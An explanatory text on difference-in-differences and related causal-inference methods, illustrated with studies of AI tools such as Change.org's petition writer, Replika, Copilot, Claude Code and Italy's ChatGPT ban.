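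Noisy data can also hide a real difference in trends. Suppose the gap was widening by half a report every quarter, and the estimate of that slope has a standard error of 0.4. A conventional significance test would miss the drift about three times in four. If the before and after measurements were a year apart, the drift alone would account for two of the three extra reports. *Trading Scope for Credibility in Difference-in-Differences* (2026) notes that such tests often lack the power to detect violations large enough to matter.

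Relying on the test can make the bias worse. If the gap was already widening before launch, the data tend to pass when chance has lowered the last figure before launch, making the earlier trend look flat. Measuring the effect from that low baseline then exaggerates it. Roth and colleagues call this pre-test bias. They also note that a study that fails the test may still contain useful information about the effect.

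Another check is to use a placebo date. The researcher pretends that the launch happened a year early, runs the same analysis on data from before the real launch, and should find an effect close to zero. This can reveal a seasonal difference between the regions, but not a one-off event that coincided with the real launch.

A placebo outcome can sometimes reveal such an event. In the example, the operator could look at complaints about failed payments, which the assistant cannot affect. If those also rose by three more in the region with access than in the region without it, people there have probably started reporting everything more often.

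### Letting the trends differ a little

Parallel trends almost never hold exactly, so it is more useful to ask how large a violation would change the conclusion. Rambachan and Roth (2023) address this in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends* by limiting how far violations after the launch can depart from the differences in trend before it.

One version of their method starts from the largest quarter-to-quarter change in the gap before the launch, which is 0.5 in the table above. The researcher assumes that factors unrelated to the assistant moved the gap by at most M̄ times that amount in the launch quarter. With M̄ = 1, the effect lies between 2.5 and 3.5, and with M̄ = 2, it lies between 2 and 4. The range reaches zero only at M̄ = 6. A real analysis would widen these ranges to allow for sampling error, so they would reach zero at a smaller M̄.

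When the gap was already widening steadily, it makes more sense to use a bound that extends the earlier trend in a straight line and lets the slope change by at most M each period. *Beyond Parallel Trends in Staggered Difference-in-Differences* (2026) points out that M = 0 means continuing the line. If the gap had gone from 1 to 1.5 to 2 before the launch, the line would put it at 2.5 afterwards, and the observed gap of 5 would imply an effect of 2.5.

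Real results tend to be more fragile than the invented one. In *How Far Can Parallel Trends Bend Before DiD Breaks?*, Mendez (2026) works through the 2014 expansion of Medicaid, the American public health insurance programme, in some states. The simple estimate is that the expansion raised insurance coverage by 6.18 percentage points. The data no longer rule out zero effect once M̄ reaches a value between 1.5 and 2. No formula can settle whether that is good enough, because it depends on what else was happening in those states in 2014.

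### An AI writing tool on Change.org

In 2023 the petition website Change.org introduced a tool that drafts a petition from a short description of the cause. The company launched it fully in the United States, Britain and Canada at the start of October, but not in Australia until late December. Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2026), in *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, used those eleven weeks of unequal access to estimate the tool's effects. They attribute the delay to internal logistics, but say uncertainty about AI legislation may also have contributed. Both explanations are reassuring because neither has much to do with how Australian petitions were faring.

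The main analysis covers 279,131 English-language petitions, of which 237,020 date from the 65 weeks before April 2023 and 42,111 from the eleven weeks. Corpus and colleagues left out the six months in between, when Change.org was testing the tool on an unknown share of users. They ran the regression described above, with countries as the groups and weeks as the periods.

| Measure | Before the tool | Estimated effect of access | 95% confidence interval |
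|---|---|---|---|
| Median length | 110 words | +53.6 words | 47.1 to 60.2 |
| Median reading level, in US school grades | 8 | +1.5 | 1.1 to 1.8 |
| Variety of vocabulary, from 0 to 1 | 0.80 | +0.049 | 0.047 to 0.050 |
| Average similarity between petitions, from −1 to 1 | 0.24 | +0.056 | 0.049 to 0.063 |
| Share with a comment within 30 days | 35% | −2.5 points | −6.4 to 1.3 |
| Share with at least ten signatures | 39% | −5.3 points | below zero (p = 0.001) |

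Petitions became about 50% longer, harder to read and more similar to one another. Words such as "implement" and "establish" became much more common in titles. Yet petitions did not attract more support. The interval for comments rules out an improvement of more than 1.3 points, so any benefit was small.

Poor writing doesn't seem to explain this. Fourteen graduate students rated 417 petitions on a five-point scale, and petitions from after the launch scored higher than earlier ones for both writing quality (3.4 against 2.7) and persuasiveness (3.1 against 2.5). Corpus and colleagues suggest that the drafts may have lacked substance, that readers may have suspected AI use, or that people who put less work into a petition may also have done less to promote it, but they can't separate these explanations with their data.

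All the estimates measure the effect of having access to the tool. In the last week of the comparison, a classifier built for the study labelled 67.9% of petitions in the three countries as AI-written, compared with 27.7% in Australia, where some writers were probably using outside chatbots. The effect of using the tool on petition length is therefore probably larger than 54 words.

Several checks support the design. Trends before April 2023 did not differ significantly between the groups on the measures of text, comments and signatures. A placebo launch in October 2022 produced no significant effects, so a regular seasonal difference between the hemispheres is a less likely explanation. The most convincing evidence is that the share of titles containing "implement" jumped in the other three countries in October, then in Australia around December, when Australia got the tool. An unrelated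 event could explain this pattern only if it affected the two groups at those same times.

The number of people writing petitions failed the parallel trends check because it had followed different trends in the two groups even before the tool existed. Corpus and colleagues used a forecasting model for that outcome instead and found no significant change. Researchers need to check each outcome separately, since the same two groups can satisfy the parallel trends assumption for one outcome and violate it for another.

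The study's evidence on individual writers is weaker. Among people who wrote one petition before getting access to the tool and another afterwards, the second petition had 25% lower odds of receiving a comment. But among people who wrote both petitions without access, the second also had about 18% lower odds. The difference between these declines could easily be due to chance, so it adds little evidence that the tool did harm.

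### Relying on one comparison country

Because Australia is the only comparison country, the estimated effect includes the influence of anything peculiar to Australia during those eleven weeks. For example, Australians voted in a national referendum on Indigenous representation on 14 October 2023. If the campaign made them more likely to sign and comment on petitions, the tool would appear to have reduced support in the other countries. The estimates were also negative for petitions on topics such as popular culture and consumer products, so the referendum probably does not fully explain them. But collecting more Australian petitions would not show how Australians would have behaved without the referendum.

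This also makes the confidence intervals hard to trust. Roth and colleagues explain that standard methods assume many separate treated groups and many untreated ones, but this study has three treated countries and one untreated. Corpus and colleagues treated months as the independent units in their main intervals. When they used countries instead, the interval for length widened to between 39 and 68 extra words, and the one for signatures ran from −11.6 to 0.95 points, which includes zero. They warn that four countries are too few for that method to be reliable either.

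This problem affects the findings about the text much less than the fall in signatures. A sudden 49% increase in length is far larger than the ordinary drift between similar countries, and the differences in the text shrank once Australians got the tool. A five-point fall in the share of petitions reaching ten signatures could plausibly come from national news. The safest reading is that the tool changed the writing a great deal and did not noticeably help the petitions, and that the evidence that it hurt them is weak.

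Comparing the United States, Britain and Canada with Australia one at a time gave similar results, but the three comparisons aren't independent because they all use the same Australian figures. More untreated countries would help. New Zealand and India also got the tool late, but Corpus and colleagues left them out of the main analysis because their earlier trends didn't match. Results were similar when they included both countries in a synthetic control, a weighted mix of untreated countries. Choosing Australia because it passed the check on earlier trends may have introduced some pre-test bias.

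### People who seek out an AI companion

Change.org decided which countries got its tool first, but people usually choose for themselves whether to use a companion chatbot, which makes a credible comparison much harder to find. In *Mental Health Impacts of AI Companions*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) studied Reddit posts by users of Replika, a chatbot that offers friendship or romance. They identified 3,451 people who had written phrases like "my Replika" and collected everything those people posted in the year before and the year after their first post in a Replika forum.

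Yuan and colleagues built three comparison groups: people who posted in forums about ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini; people who posted in forums about voice assistants; and people who had not posted about AI assistants. The last group had no start date, so the researchers gave each member a placebo date.

To make the groups comparable, Yuan and colleagues estimated each person's propensity score, the probability of being a Replika user given their earlier behaviour. The inputs included how often people posted, their 500 most common words, and how much of their writing sounded lonely, depressed or suicidal. The researchers divided the scores into 100 bands and compared people within the same band. After they dropped bands with too few people, 70 bands and 1,984 Replika users remained. The largest difference between the groups on any input fell from 0.42 to 0.23 standard deviations, just below the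 conventional limit of 0.25.

Classifiers trained on posts from forums about loneliness and suicide then labelled everyone's writing. The difference-in-differences estimates below are percentage-point changes in the share of posts with each label. All are statistically significant.

| Comparison group | Language about loneliness | Language about suicidal ideation |
|---|---|---|
| Posters in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini forums | +0.58 | +1.39 |
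| Posters in voice-assistant forums | +0.58 | +0.95 |
| People who did not post about AI | +0.44 | +0.61 |

If Replika caused these increases, they would be alarming in a product with tens of millions of users. But people who look for a companion chatbot may already be changing in ways that other people aren't. Yuan and colleagues interviewed 18 users of companion chatbots, and some described starting during periods of loneliness or when other support felt out of reach. One man modelled his chatbot on a partner who had died. Suppose someone loses a partner in April and downloads Replika in May. They would express more loneliness in their writing over the next year with or without the chatbot. Matching them with someone who wrote similarly over the previous year can't account for the effect of the death, because eleven of those twelve months came before it.

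Matching may also have created part of the effect. Suppose 4% of a typical Replika user's posts sound lonely, against 2% for a typical film fan. Matching would pair the Replika user with a film fan who also scored 4% last year. That was probably an unusually lonely year for the film fan, whose score will tend to drop back towards 2%. The Replika user stays at 4%, so the estimated effect could be as large as two percentage points even if the chatbot did nothing. The average loneliness scores that Yuan and colleagues report fit this pattern, barely changing among Replika users but falling in all three comparison groups. Suicidal language rose among Replika users, though it also fell in the other groups.

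The start date is also a problem. Someone's first post in a Replika forum may come months after they started using the app, so the "before" year can include use. By definition, all their posts in those forums fall in the "after" period. Unless the analysis excluded these posts, conversations about wanting company would add to the loneliness count simply because the person had joined a forum where people discuss it.

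Yuan and colleagues assessed parallel trends by inspecting smoothed graphs by eye. They acknowledge that the study can't establish causation and that life events might explain the results. The results point in the same direction as those of the deactivation trial by Zhao and colleagues, in which loneliness fell after people gave up AI assistants, but that trial mostly involved people who used ChatGPT for productivity. The Reddit study justifies a stronger study of companion chatbots, but its evidence is too weak to estimate reliably how much harm they do.

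### Where to look for a comparison group

The most useful fact about a comparison group is why it didn't have the system. Australians lacked the petition tool because of a company's logistics, whereas most people on Reddit lacked Replika because they had not looked for it. Whether someone looked for Replika is much more likely to be connected to how lonely they will be next year.

Comparing places is attractive when a developer sets the launch dates, because residents can't easily choose when they get access. It helps to pick places that share a language and a version of the product, and to include several that have the product and several that don't.

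Comparing users gives far larger samples but brings back self-selection. Comparing people who start using a companion in March with people who will start in September reduces this problem, since both groups eventually want one. The later starters may still be less lonely in March, and the regression needs some care when there are many start dates. People on a waiting list would be a better comparison group, if the company admits them in an order unrelated to their loneliness.

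Researchers can also compare kinds of work that a system does and doesn't support. Xu and colleagues did this with programming languages inside Microsoft. Yeverechyahu, Mayya and Oestreicher-Singer (2024) did it with public software packages in *The Impact of Large Language Models on Open-Source Innovation*. They date Copilot's launch to October 2021, when the preview became available in several code editors with support for Python but not for R, another language popular for data analysis. The model behind Copilot could write R, but GitHub left R out for business reasons. The researchers matched 1,187 Python packages with the same number of R packages based on earlier activity. In their main estimate, Python packages gained 6.8 more commits per quarter than R packages, a rise of about 40% on the Python packages' earlier average of 17.2. Other versions of the comparison gave increases as low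 as 28%.

The exclusion was partly related to the languages' prospects. GitHub considered whether it could sell corporate licences and support customers, so it had reason to favour languages that businesses were adopting. If Python was gaining contributors faster than R in 2022 because of the boom in machine learning, some of the 40% was due to the boom. Yeverechyahu and colleagues found no significant differences in trend before the launch, but those earlier trends wouldn't reveal a boom that accelerated afterwards.

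Yeverechyahu and colleagues therefore tried comparisons with different weaknesses. Activity in Rust, which Copilot supported, also rose relative to Haskell, which it didn't, and neither language is used mainly for data analysis. They also compared the Python packages with themselves in 2016 to 2018, and found increases of 20% to 27%. This removes any difference between languages but assumes that, without Copilot, activity would have followed the same course in both periods. Since no single flaw affects all of these comparisons in the same way, their agreement on a substantial increase is more convincing than any one estimate, though the exact size remains uncertain. The analysis ends at the release of ChatGPT in late 2022, when R programmers also got an AI that could write code for them.

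## Rollouts in several waves and effects that grow

Difference-in-differences is fairly simple when every group starts on the same date. If groups start at different times and the effect grows over time after each start, the usual regression can even get the sign of the effect wrong. This can happen even when parallel trends holds exactly and the data contain no noise.

Suppose a company gives its support staff an AI assistant, starting with one office in period 2 and adding a second in period 3. The invented figures below are the number of customer problems each worker solves per day. An asterisk marks the periods when an office has the assistant. Without the assistant, both offices would have stayed at 20.

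| Office | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 20 | 21* | 24* |
| Late | 20 | 20 | 21* |

The early office gains 1 in period 2 and 4 in period 3, once people know how to use the assistant. The late office gains 1 in period 3. These effects are all positive and average 2, but the regression with group and period effects gives β = −0.5, as if the assistant slowed people down.

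In this example, the regression is averaging two simple comparisons. One looks at the change from period 1 to period 2, when the late office still has no assistant:

(21 − 20) − (20 − 20) = 1

That is the correct effect for the early office in period 2. The other comparison looks at the change from period 2 to period 3, when the late office gets the assistant. The early office serves as the comparison group, although it already has the assistant:

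(21 − 20) − (24 − 21) = −2

The assistant caused the early office's improvement of 3, but the regression subtracts that improvement as if it would have happened anyway. The average of 1 and −2 is −0.5.

The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed that the regression estimate in a staggered rollout is always a weighted average of two-group comparisons like these, including some with groups that already have the treatment. The same estimate can also be written in terms of the three effects:

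β = 1 × 1 − 0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 1 = −0.5

The early office's gain in period 3 has a negative weight, so a larger gain there lowers the assistant's estimated effect. If the table had counted harm reports, a growing harm would have looked like a small benefit.

The regression works if the effect stays constant. If the early office had stayed at 21, both comparisons would have given 1. The chatbot in the earlier stepped-wedge example always added three points, so the regression would have given the right answer there too. When effects grow, randomizing the order of the waves doesn't prevent the problem, because the early groups still serve as comparisons for the late ones.

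Fading effects cause the opposite error. If each office gained 4 at first and the early office's gain then fell to 1, the regression would give 5.5, which is more than any office gained.

### Estimating one effect at a time

Callaway and Sant'Anna (2018), in *Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods*, set out a repair with three steps. The researcher first sorts people or places into waves by the period in which they started. Next comes a separate estimate for each wave g in each period t from its start onwards. It takes the wave's change since the last period before it started and subtracts the change over the same time among those who still have no access:

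ATT(g, t) = E[Y_t − Y_(g−1) | wave g] − E[Y_t − Y_(g−1) | no access by t]

ATT stands for the average treatment effect on the treated. The comparison group can include people who never get access and people who get it later, but never people who already have it. The researcher then averages the separate effects using explicitly stated weights.

In the two-office example, this method can estimate only the early office's gain of 1 in period 2. By period 3 both offices have the assistant, so no method can estimate the other two effects without further assumptions. If we add a third office that never gets the assistant and stays at 20, the method recovers all three effects (1, 4 and 1) and their average of 2. With three offices of equal size, the usual regression gives 1, which now has the right sign but is half the true average, because the regression puts no weight on the gain of 4.

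Effects can be averaged in several ways, depending on the question. Averaging by time since the start shows whether a chatbot's effect on loneliness builds up over months of use. Averaging by calendar month can show whether harm rose when the developer changed the model, though other events that month could also explain a rise. Averaging by wave shows whether the first users gained more than later ones. A common choice is to weight each wave by its size, as *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (2025) did for software projects that adopted the coding tool Cursor.

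The corrected method still depends on parallel trends. Callaway and Sant'Anna applied it to minimum wage increases that US states made in different years. A version of the usual regression found no loss of teenage employment, whereas their method found some. But their test on earlier data rejected parallel trends, so they advised caution about the new result too. Their method also assumes that treatment continues once it has started, which is a problem when people cancel and restart AI subscriptions.

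### Why the effects of AI change

AI products are especially prone to this bias because their effects rarely stay constant. Users learn which tasks to hand over and how much to trust the answers, and developers replace the models. Someone who starts in January may have a much better model by June, while someone who starts in June has the better model from the first day but no experience using it.

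Effects can also change direction. Xu, Medappa and Tunc (2026), in *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?*, studied software projects that adopted GitHub's AI code reviewer. People submitted more changes at first but fewer later, while submissions from automated accounts stayed higher. A single average over the period would hide that reversal, even with a perfect comparison group.

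### AI assistance in customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) shows what the method can achieve under good conditions. It studies the rollout of an AI assistant to customer support workers at a large software company. The workers, mostly in the Philippines, answered technical questions from small American businesses. The assistant was built on GPT-3, a very old model by current standards, and suggested replies during live chats that workers could edit or ignore.

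The company introduced the assistant mainly between autumn 2020 and early 2021. Workers got access after a three-hour online training session. Only two people ran the sessions, both alongside other full-time duties, and the company had also capped how many workers could have the assistant. Managers chose who attended and tended to send members of the same team to different sessions, so that enough people remained to answer customers. In the average team, 5% of active workers had access in October 2020 and 70% in January 2021.

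The data cover three million chats and 5,172 workers, 1,636 of whom were observed after getting access to the assistant. Before getting access, these workers already resolved 2.0 problems an hour, while those who never got it resolved 1.7, so comparing users with non-users would have exaggerated the effect. The main regression instead compared changes within each worker. It also controlled for months in the job, since new workers improve quickly with or without AI.

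Access raised the number of problems resolved per hour by 0.30, or 15%. Chats had averaged 43 minutes and became 3.7 minutes shorter, and workers handled more of them at once. Neither the share of problems resolved nor customer satisfaction changed significantly.

Most of the gain came from newer workers. People with less than a month in the job resolved 0.7 more problems an hour, while those with more than a year showed no gain. Workers with two months' experience did as well with the assistant as workers with more than six months' experience did without it. Output rose by 36% among the fifth of workers with the lowest skill scores and did not change significantly among the fifth with the highest. With the assistant, the best workers also resolved a slightly smaller share of problems and received slightly lower customer ratings. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) also reports evidence, from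 a later field experiment at Alibaba, that AI can disrupt the work of top performers.

Sorting workers by past performance can create a pattern like this by itself, as it may have done in the earlier study of Copilot at Microsoft. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked for this and found that output rose after access among low, middle and high performers. Sorting is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, though it could still exaggerate the gap. The result by experience is more reliable, because time in the job doesn't rise and fall by chance.

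The staggered timing mattered little here. Brynjolfsson and colleagues re-estimated the effect with several methods designed for staggered rollouts, including Callaway and Sant'Anna's, and got similar results. One likely reason is that more than 3,500 workers never got the assistant, so the regression had plenty of valid comparisons. Another is that the effect appeared in the first month, grew slightly in the second and then stayed about the same, so there was little later growth for the regression to subtract by mistake.

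The managers' choices are a bigger concern than the regression, because the estimate would be too high if they chose workers who were about to improve. To check this, Brynjolfsson and colleagues predicted each worker's start date from the date when the first person on the same team got access, which depends much less on a manager's opinion of that worker. This gave a gain of 0.55 problems solved an hour, compared with the main estimate of 0.30, so there is no sign that favouritism inflated that estimate.

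The company had also run a small randomised pilot with about 50 workers, but the researchers had no record of who was in its control group, so they compared the pilot's users with all workers without access. The results were similar, but this comparison loses most of the benefit of randomisation.

### Start dates set by an organisation

Training slots are a good source of variation because they have little to do with how a worker's output was about to change. *When Less Is More* (Gong, Hou and colleagues, 2026) has a similar advantage. It studies a Chinese medical-device company that told about 5,000 employees to send its internal chatbot at least 200 queries a month. After complaints, head office lowered the target to 100 in July 2025.

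Head office announced the change in a memo rather than a formal notice, and branches interpreted it differently. Of the 42 branches in the study, 19 switched in July, eight between August and December, and 15 were still enforcing the old target at the end of the year. Employees in the branches that had not switched served as the comparison group.

| Outcome per employee per month | Estimated effect of the lower target | Standard error |
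|---|---|---|
| All queries | −28.7 | 5.8 |
| Repeated or off-task queries | −26.0 | 3.1 |
| New, work-related queries | −2.7 | 4.6 |
| Sales, among sales staff | about +7% | about 3 points |

About 90% of the lost queries were repeated or unrelated to work, so the higher target had mostly produced busywork. A method that never uses already-switched branches as comparisons gave similar results. The study measures the effect of a lower target, not of access to AI, because everyone had the chatbot throughout.

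The evidence that useful queries held steady is weaker than the headline suggests. The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of about 12 work-related queries a month to a gain of about 6. Allowing each branch its own trend made the estimated loss larger and marginally significant.

The timing wasn't random either, since local managers decided how to interpret the memo. Before the change, 51% of employees in branches that later switched used the chatbot, compared with 39% in branches that never switched. That difference isn't statistically significant, but with only 42 branches, a real difference could easily go undetected. Still, one employee's workload is much less likely to affect how a personnel office interprets a memo than whether that employee decides to start using AI.

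### Start dates chosen by users

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 564 developers at a software company between January 2024 and April 2026. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set the goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. Developers chose when to start using Cursor or Claude Code, and 113 never did, according to the tools' usage logs.

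The estimated effect of using AI on monthly pull requests depends heavily on the method:

| Method | Estimated increase |
|---|---|
| One adjustment for the whole period after the goal was set | 42% |
| Separate adjustment for every month | 22% |
| Callaway and Sant'Anna's method | 18%, not significant |
| Another method that excludes existing users from the comparison | 14%, p < 0.10 |

The largest drop, from 42% to 22%, comes from better adjustment for company-wide changes. Only the later drop, to 18% or 14%, comes with removing existing AI users from the comparison group.

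Removing the bad comparisons raised the estimate in the two-office example but lowered it here. He and colleagues say the stricter methods understate an effect that grows with use, because these methods count a steep company-wide rise in output in early 2026 as a general change over time, not an effect of AI. Growth alone is not a good reason to expect an underestimate, since these methods are designed to handle growing effects. They would underestimate the effect if AI had also raised output in the comparison group, which is plausible because the company had labelled at least one pull request as AI-written for 36 of the 113 supposed non-users. By early 2026, few developers remained who had not adopted AI, so the comparison had also become imprecise.

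None of these methods accounts for why a developer started in a particular month. Someone who begins a big project in September may install Claude Code that month and also submit more work, whether or not the tool helps. He et al. acknowledge this problem and are more confident that AI increased output than they are about how much.

The problem is worse in *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers*, where Quispe and Xu (2026) ask whether Claude Code leads people to work in more programming languages. They studied 5,346 developers on GitHub and dated adoption by each person's first public commit naming Claude as a co-author. The 2,533 who adopted between October 2025 and January 2026 served, until their own adoption, as the comparison group for earlier adopters.

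Before adopting Claude Code, developers worked in an average of 0.9 languages a month. Using Callaway and Sant'Anna's method, Quispe and Xu found that adoption raised this number by 2.5 in the month of adoption, 1.2 the next month and 0.7 the month after. When they excluded commits that named Claude as a co-author, the increase in the month of adoption was still 1.7. They found no effect when they used placebo adoption dates a year before the real ones.

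These checks can't rule out that the decision to use a new language came first. A developer who decides to build something in an unfamiliar language, such as Rust, may install Claude Code for that reason. The developer would then start using both at about the same time even if the tool made no difference. Quispe and Xu acknowledge this and describe their results as associations.

Much of the increase may come from how adoption is dated. Everyone is, by definition, active on GitHub in the month they adopt, whereas the earlier average of 0.9 includes many months with no public activity. In earlier months when the early adopters used at least one programming language, they averaged 2.9. Adding the increase of 2.5 to 0.9 gives about 3.4, which is not much higher. The placebo dates wouldn't reveal this problem, because nobody had to be active on them. Idle months may not explain the whole increase,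 since it was still 2.1 among people who had been active in at least half of their earlier months.

Quispe and Xu say a causal claim would need a source of variation that developers don't control. They suggest regional launches of a free tier, price changes, or eligibility cutoffs for institutional subscriptions. Any of these would make some people more likely to start in a given month for reasons unrelated to their next project.

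### Waves with only a few members

Even a well-chosen start date is of little use if hardly anyone starts using the system then. Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload*, a study of software that listens to a consultation and drafts the medical note. An American health system introduced the software across 14 emergency departments. A few clinicians had it in spring 2024, but most gained access in March 2025.

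One analysis used difference-in-differences to study how many hours passed between the decision to discharge or admit a patient and the completion of the note:

| Group | Before the main rollout | After it | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notes written with AI | 19.06 | 21.31 | +2.25 |
| Notes written without AI | 27.67 | 24.86 | −2.81 |

The estimate is 2.25 − (−2.81) = +5.06 hours (p = 0.337). The 19.06 hours in the top row already come from notes written with AI, by the two or three clinicians who had it early. The 21.31 hours come from 166 clinicians, nearly all of whom started later. The top row therefore compares a few early enthusiasts with a much larger group of ordinary users, so the estimate doesn't measure whether AI delayed the notes. Kashiouris and colleagues interpret the result as the early group's advantage shrinking, which is a better description than an effect of AI.

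The estimate is also very imprecise. Its p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from roughly 5 hours faster to 15 hours slower. The early group's 205 notes are not independent observations, because only three clinicians wrote them and each has their own habits. Suppose clinicians' usual completion times have a standard deviation of 10 hours. An average over three clinicians then has a standard error of 10/√3, or about 6 hours, no matter how many notes each of them writes or how many notes are in the comparison group (here, 248,634).

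Researchers usually allow for such habits by clustering, which means calculating the standard error as if each clinician or branch were one unit. But the usual formula is unreliable with so few units, as with Change.org's four countries, and tends to produce intervals that are too narrow. The uncertainty is therefore probably even wider than the range of 5 hours faster to 15 hours slower.

Gong and colleagues faced a milder version of this problem because they had sales figures from only eight branches. They used a wild cluster bootstrap, which simulates data with no effect by randomly flipping the sign of all the unexplained variation in a branch at once. They then counted how often the simulated data gave a result as large as the real one. The increase in sales remained statistically significant, and its size changed little when they left out any one branch.

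They also shuffled the start dates among branches 1,000 times and re-estimated the effect each time. The real estimates for sales and for total queries were far out in the tails of the distribution of shuffled estimates. This test is easy to understand and doesn't need a formula for the standard error, but it assumes that any branch could equally well have had any other branch's start date.

Shuffling also shows why a few units can provide only weak evidence. In the Change.org study, one country out of four got the petition tool late. There are only four ways to choose that country, so the p-value could not be lower than 1 in 4, even if the real choice gave the most extreme result. With eight regions, four of which start early, there are 70 possible choices and the p-value can be as low as 1 in 70. A developer planning a staged release would therefore learn more from starting in four small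 regions than in one large one, even with the same total number of users.

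## Bans, withdrawals and updates as natural experiments

Governments and developers also withdraw AI systems. When Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, users in the country lost access at the same time, including people who would have refused to give it up for a trial. A study of the ban therefore avoids the main weakness of the Claude Code and Cursor studies, in which developers chose when to start using the tool.

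But the effect of losing a system may not be the reverse of the effect of gaining it. Suppose a programmer fixes ten bugs a week before she has a chatbot and thirteen once she has it. When a ban takes it away, she fixes only eight, because she has forgotten commands she used to know and is in the habit of asking instead of looking things up. Her output rose by three bugs a week when she gained the chatbot and fell by five when she lost it. She may get back to ten after a few months of practice, so an estimate from a short ban would overstate her long-run loss. If she can switch to a rival chatbot, she may drop only to twelve, and the drop then measures how much better the banned chatbot was than the rival.

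Feelings can be just as lopsided. People who stop smoking are often irritable for weeks, which doesn't show that cigarettes were good for them.

### Projecting from the past

A ban usually happens once, in one place. *Fostering the Ecosystem of AI for Social Impact* (Wilder and Zhou, 2025) sorts the methods for studying such an event by how many comparison units are available. Researchers use an interrupted time series if there are none and difference-in-differences if there is one. They can use synthetic control if there are many.

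An interrupted time series extends the earlier trend past the event, as with the first-year students whose loneliness was already falling. The usual regression is

Y_t = a + b × t + c × D_t + d × D_t × (t − t₀) + ε_t

Here t₀ is the date of the event, and D_t is 0 before that date and 1 from then on. The projection is a + b × t. The coefficient c is the jump at the event, and d is the change in slope afterwards, which shows whether the effect grows or fades.

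Suppose a company removes a feature from its companion chatbot. On a forum for its users, the share of posts that sound lonely had been rising by 0.1 percentage points a week and had reached 4.4%. If that trend had continued, the share would have been 4.5% the next week. It was 5.5%, so the estimated jump is one percentage point.

Something else may have made everyone sound lonelier that week, and a control series can help adjust for it. Suppose loneliness in posts on a film forum was 0.6 points higher than usual. If the companion forum had previously moved half as much as the film forum, the projection rises by 0.3 points, to 4.8%, and the estimated jump falls to 0.7 points. In the regression, this means adding a term λ × X_t, where X_t is the control series and λ is 0.5. The adjustment works only if removing the feature didn't affect the film forum, and if the two forums would otherwise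 have kept moving together as before.

### Building a synthetic comparison

When many countries have no ban, a weighted mix of them may resemble the country with the ban even if no single one does. In this invented example, a chatbot ban starts in month 4, and the figures are average loneliness scores.

| Country | Month 1 | Month 2 | Month 3 | Month 4 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the ban | 43 | 45 | 45 | 44 | |
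| A | 40 | 44 | 42 | 44 | 0.75 |
| B | 52 | 48 | 54 | 56 | 0.25 |
| C | 60 | 59 | 61 | 60 | 0 |
| Synthetic mix | 43 | 45 | 45 | 47 | |

The researcher chooses the weights that make the mix match the banned country as closely as possible before the ban. Writing Y_1t for the banned country's score in month t, Y_jt for the score of untreated country j and w_j for its weight, this means minimising

Σ_t (Y_1t − Σ_j w_j × Y_jt)²

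over the months before the ban. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, which keeps the mix within the range of real countries. Here three parts of A to one part of B match exactly. In month 4 the mix scores 47 and the banned country 44, so the ban appears to have reduced loneliness by three points.

Three months is far too short for a real study. With enough untreated countries, some mix of them will match three numbers by luck, and there is no reason to expect a lucky match to last. A match over several years is more convincing.

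To judge whether a gap of three points is unusual, researchers run a placebo test. They pretend that each untreated country had the ban, build a synthetic version of it from the other untreated countries, and calculate the gap in month 4. Country C is lonelier than A and B in every month, so its best match is B alone. The gap is 60 − 56 = 4 points, which is larger than the gap for the real ban. But B and C already differed by 7 to 11 points in the earlier months, so a gap of 4 is not unusual for them. Researchers therefore compare each country's gap with the size of its earlier gaps. The country with the ban stands out on this measure, but with only four countries, as in the Change.org study, the p-value can't be lower than 0.25. With 24 untreated countries, it could be as low as 0.04.

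### Italy's ChatGPT ban

Italy's ban on ChatGPT lasted from 31 March to 28 April 2023. The data protection authority objected to how OpenAI handled personal data, a reason unrelated to how Italian programmers' work was going, so for them the timing was close to accidental.

Three papers use difference-in-differences and public GitHub activity to estimate the ban's effect on programmers. Kreitmeir and Raschky published their first results, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), while the ban was still in force. A year later they replaced that paper with a larger study, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024). *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) follows programmers for eight weeks before the ban, four during it and four after it.

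| | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2023 | Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024 | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | over 8,000 | over 36,000 | 88,022 |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Period of the ban covered by the estimate | first two working days | first four working days | all four weeks |
| Main outcome | chance of releasing software on a given day | chance of any productive activity on a given day | number of code changes, pull requests and new projects |
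| Effect of the ban | about −50%, among users who listed an organisation | +3%, not significant | −6.4% |
| Effect on newer users | smaller fall, not significant | +8% (p < 0.10) | −15.2% |

The 50% fall is the least reliable of these results. Programmers who listed an organisation made a release, a finished version of a program that others can install, on only about 2.4% of days, and the ban cut this by an estimated 1.2 percentage points. Given the standard error, the true fall could be anywhere from about 10% to 90%. There was no significant change among users who listed no organisation, in the next three working days, or in any of the paper's three broader measures of activity. One of the sixteen main estimates was significant at the 5% level, which is about what chance alone would produce.

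Kreitmeir and Raschky thought that output recovered because programmers found ways around the ban. They looked for signs of this in daily internet data, using a version of synthetic control with other EU countries as the comparison, and concluded that some users regained access within days. If they did, the measured effect of the ban is smaller than the effect of a complete loss of ChatGPT would have been.

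The 2024 paper uses a more sensible outcome measure, since programmers were active on about 23% of days. Overall activity barely changed, with a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.9 percentage points to a rise of 2.1. Surprisingly, people who had joined GitHub in 2017 or later became more active without ChatGPT, and project owners accepted more of their changes. More experienced users closed slightly fewer issues, which are reports of bugs and other tasks. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that the ChatGPT of early 2023 gave novices wrong answers that they couldn't recognise as wrong, though they also mention that it may simply have distracted novices. The pattern did not appear when they pretended that the ban had started a week earlier, or in the week before Easter 2022.

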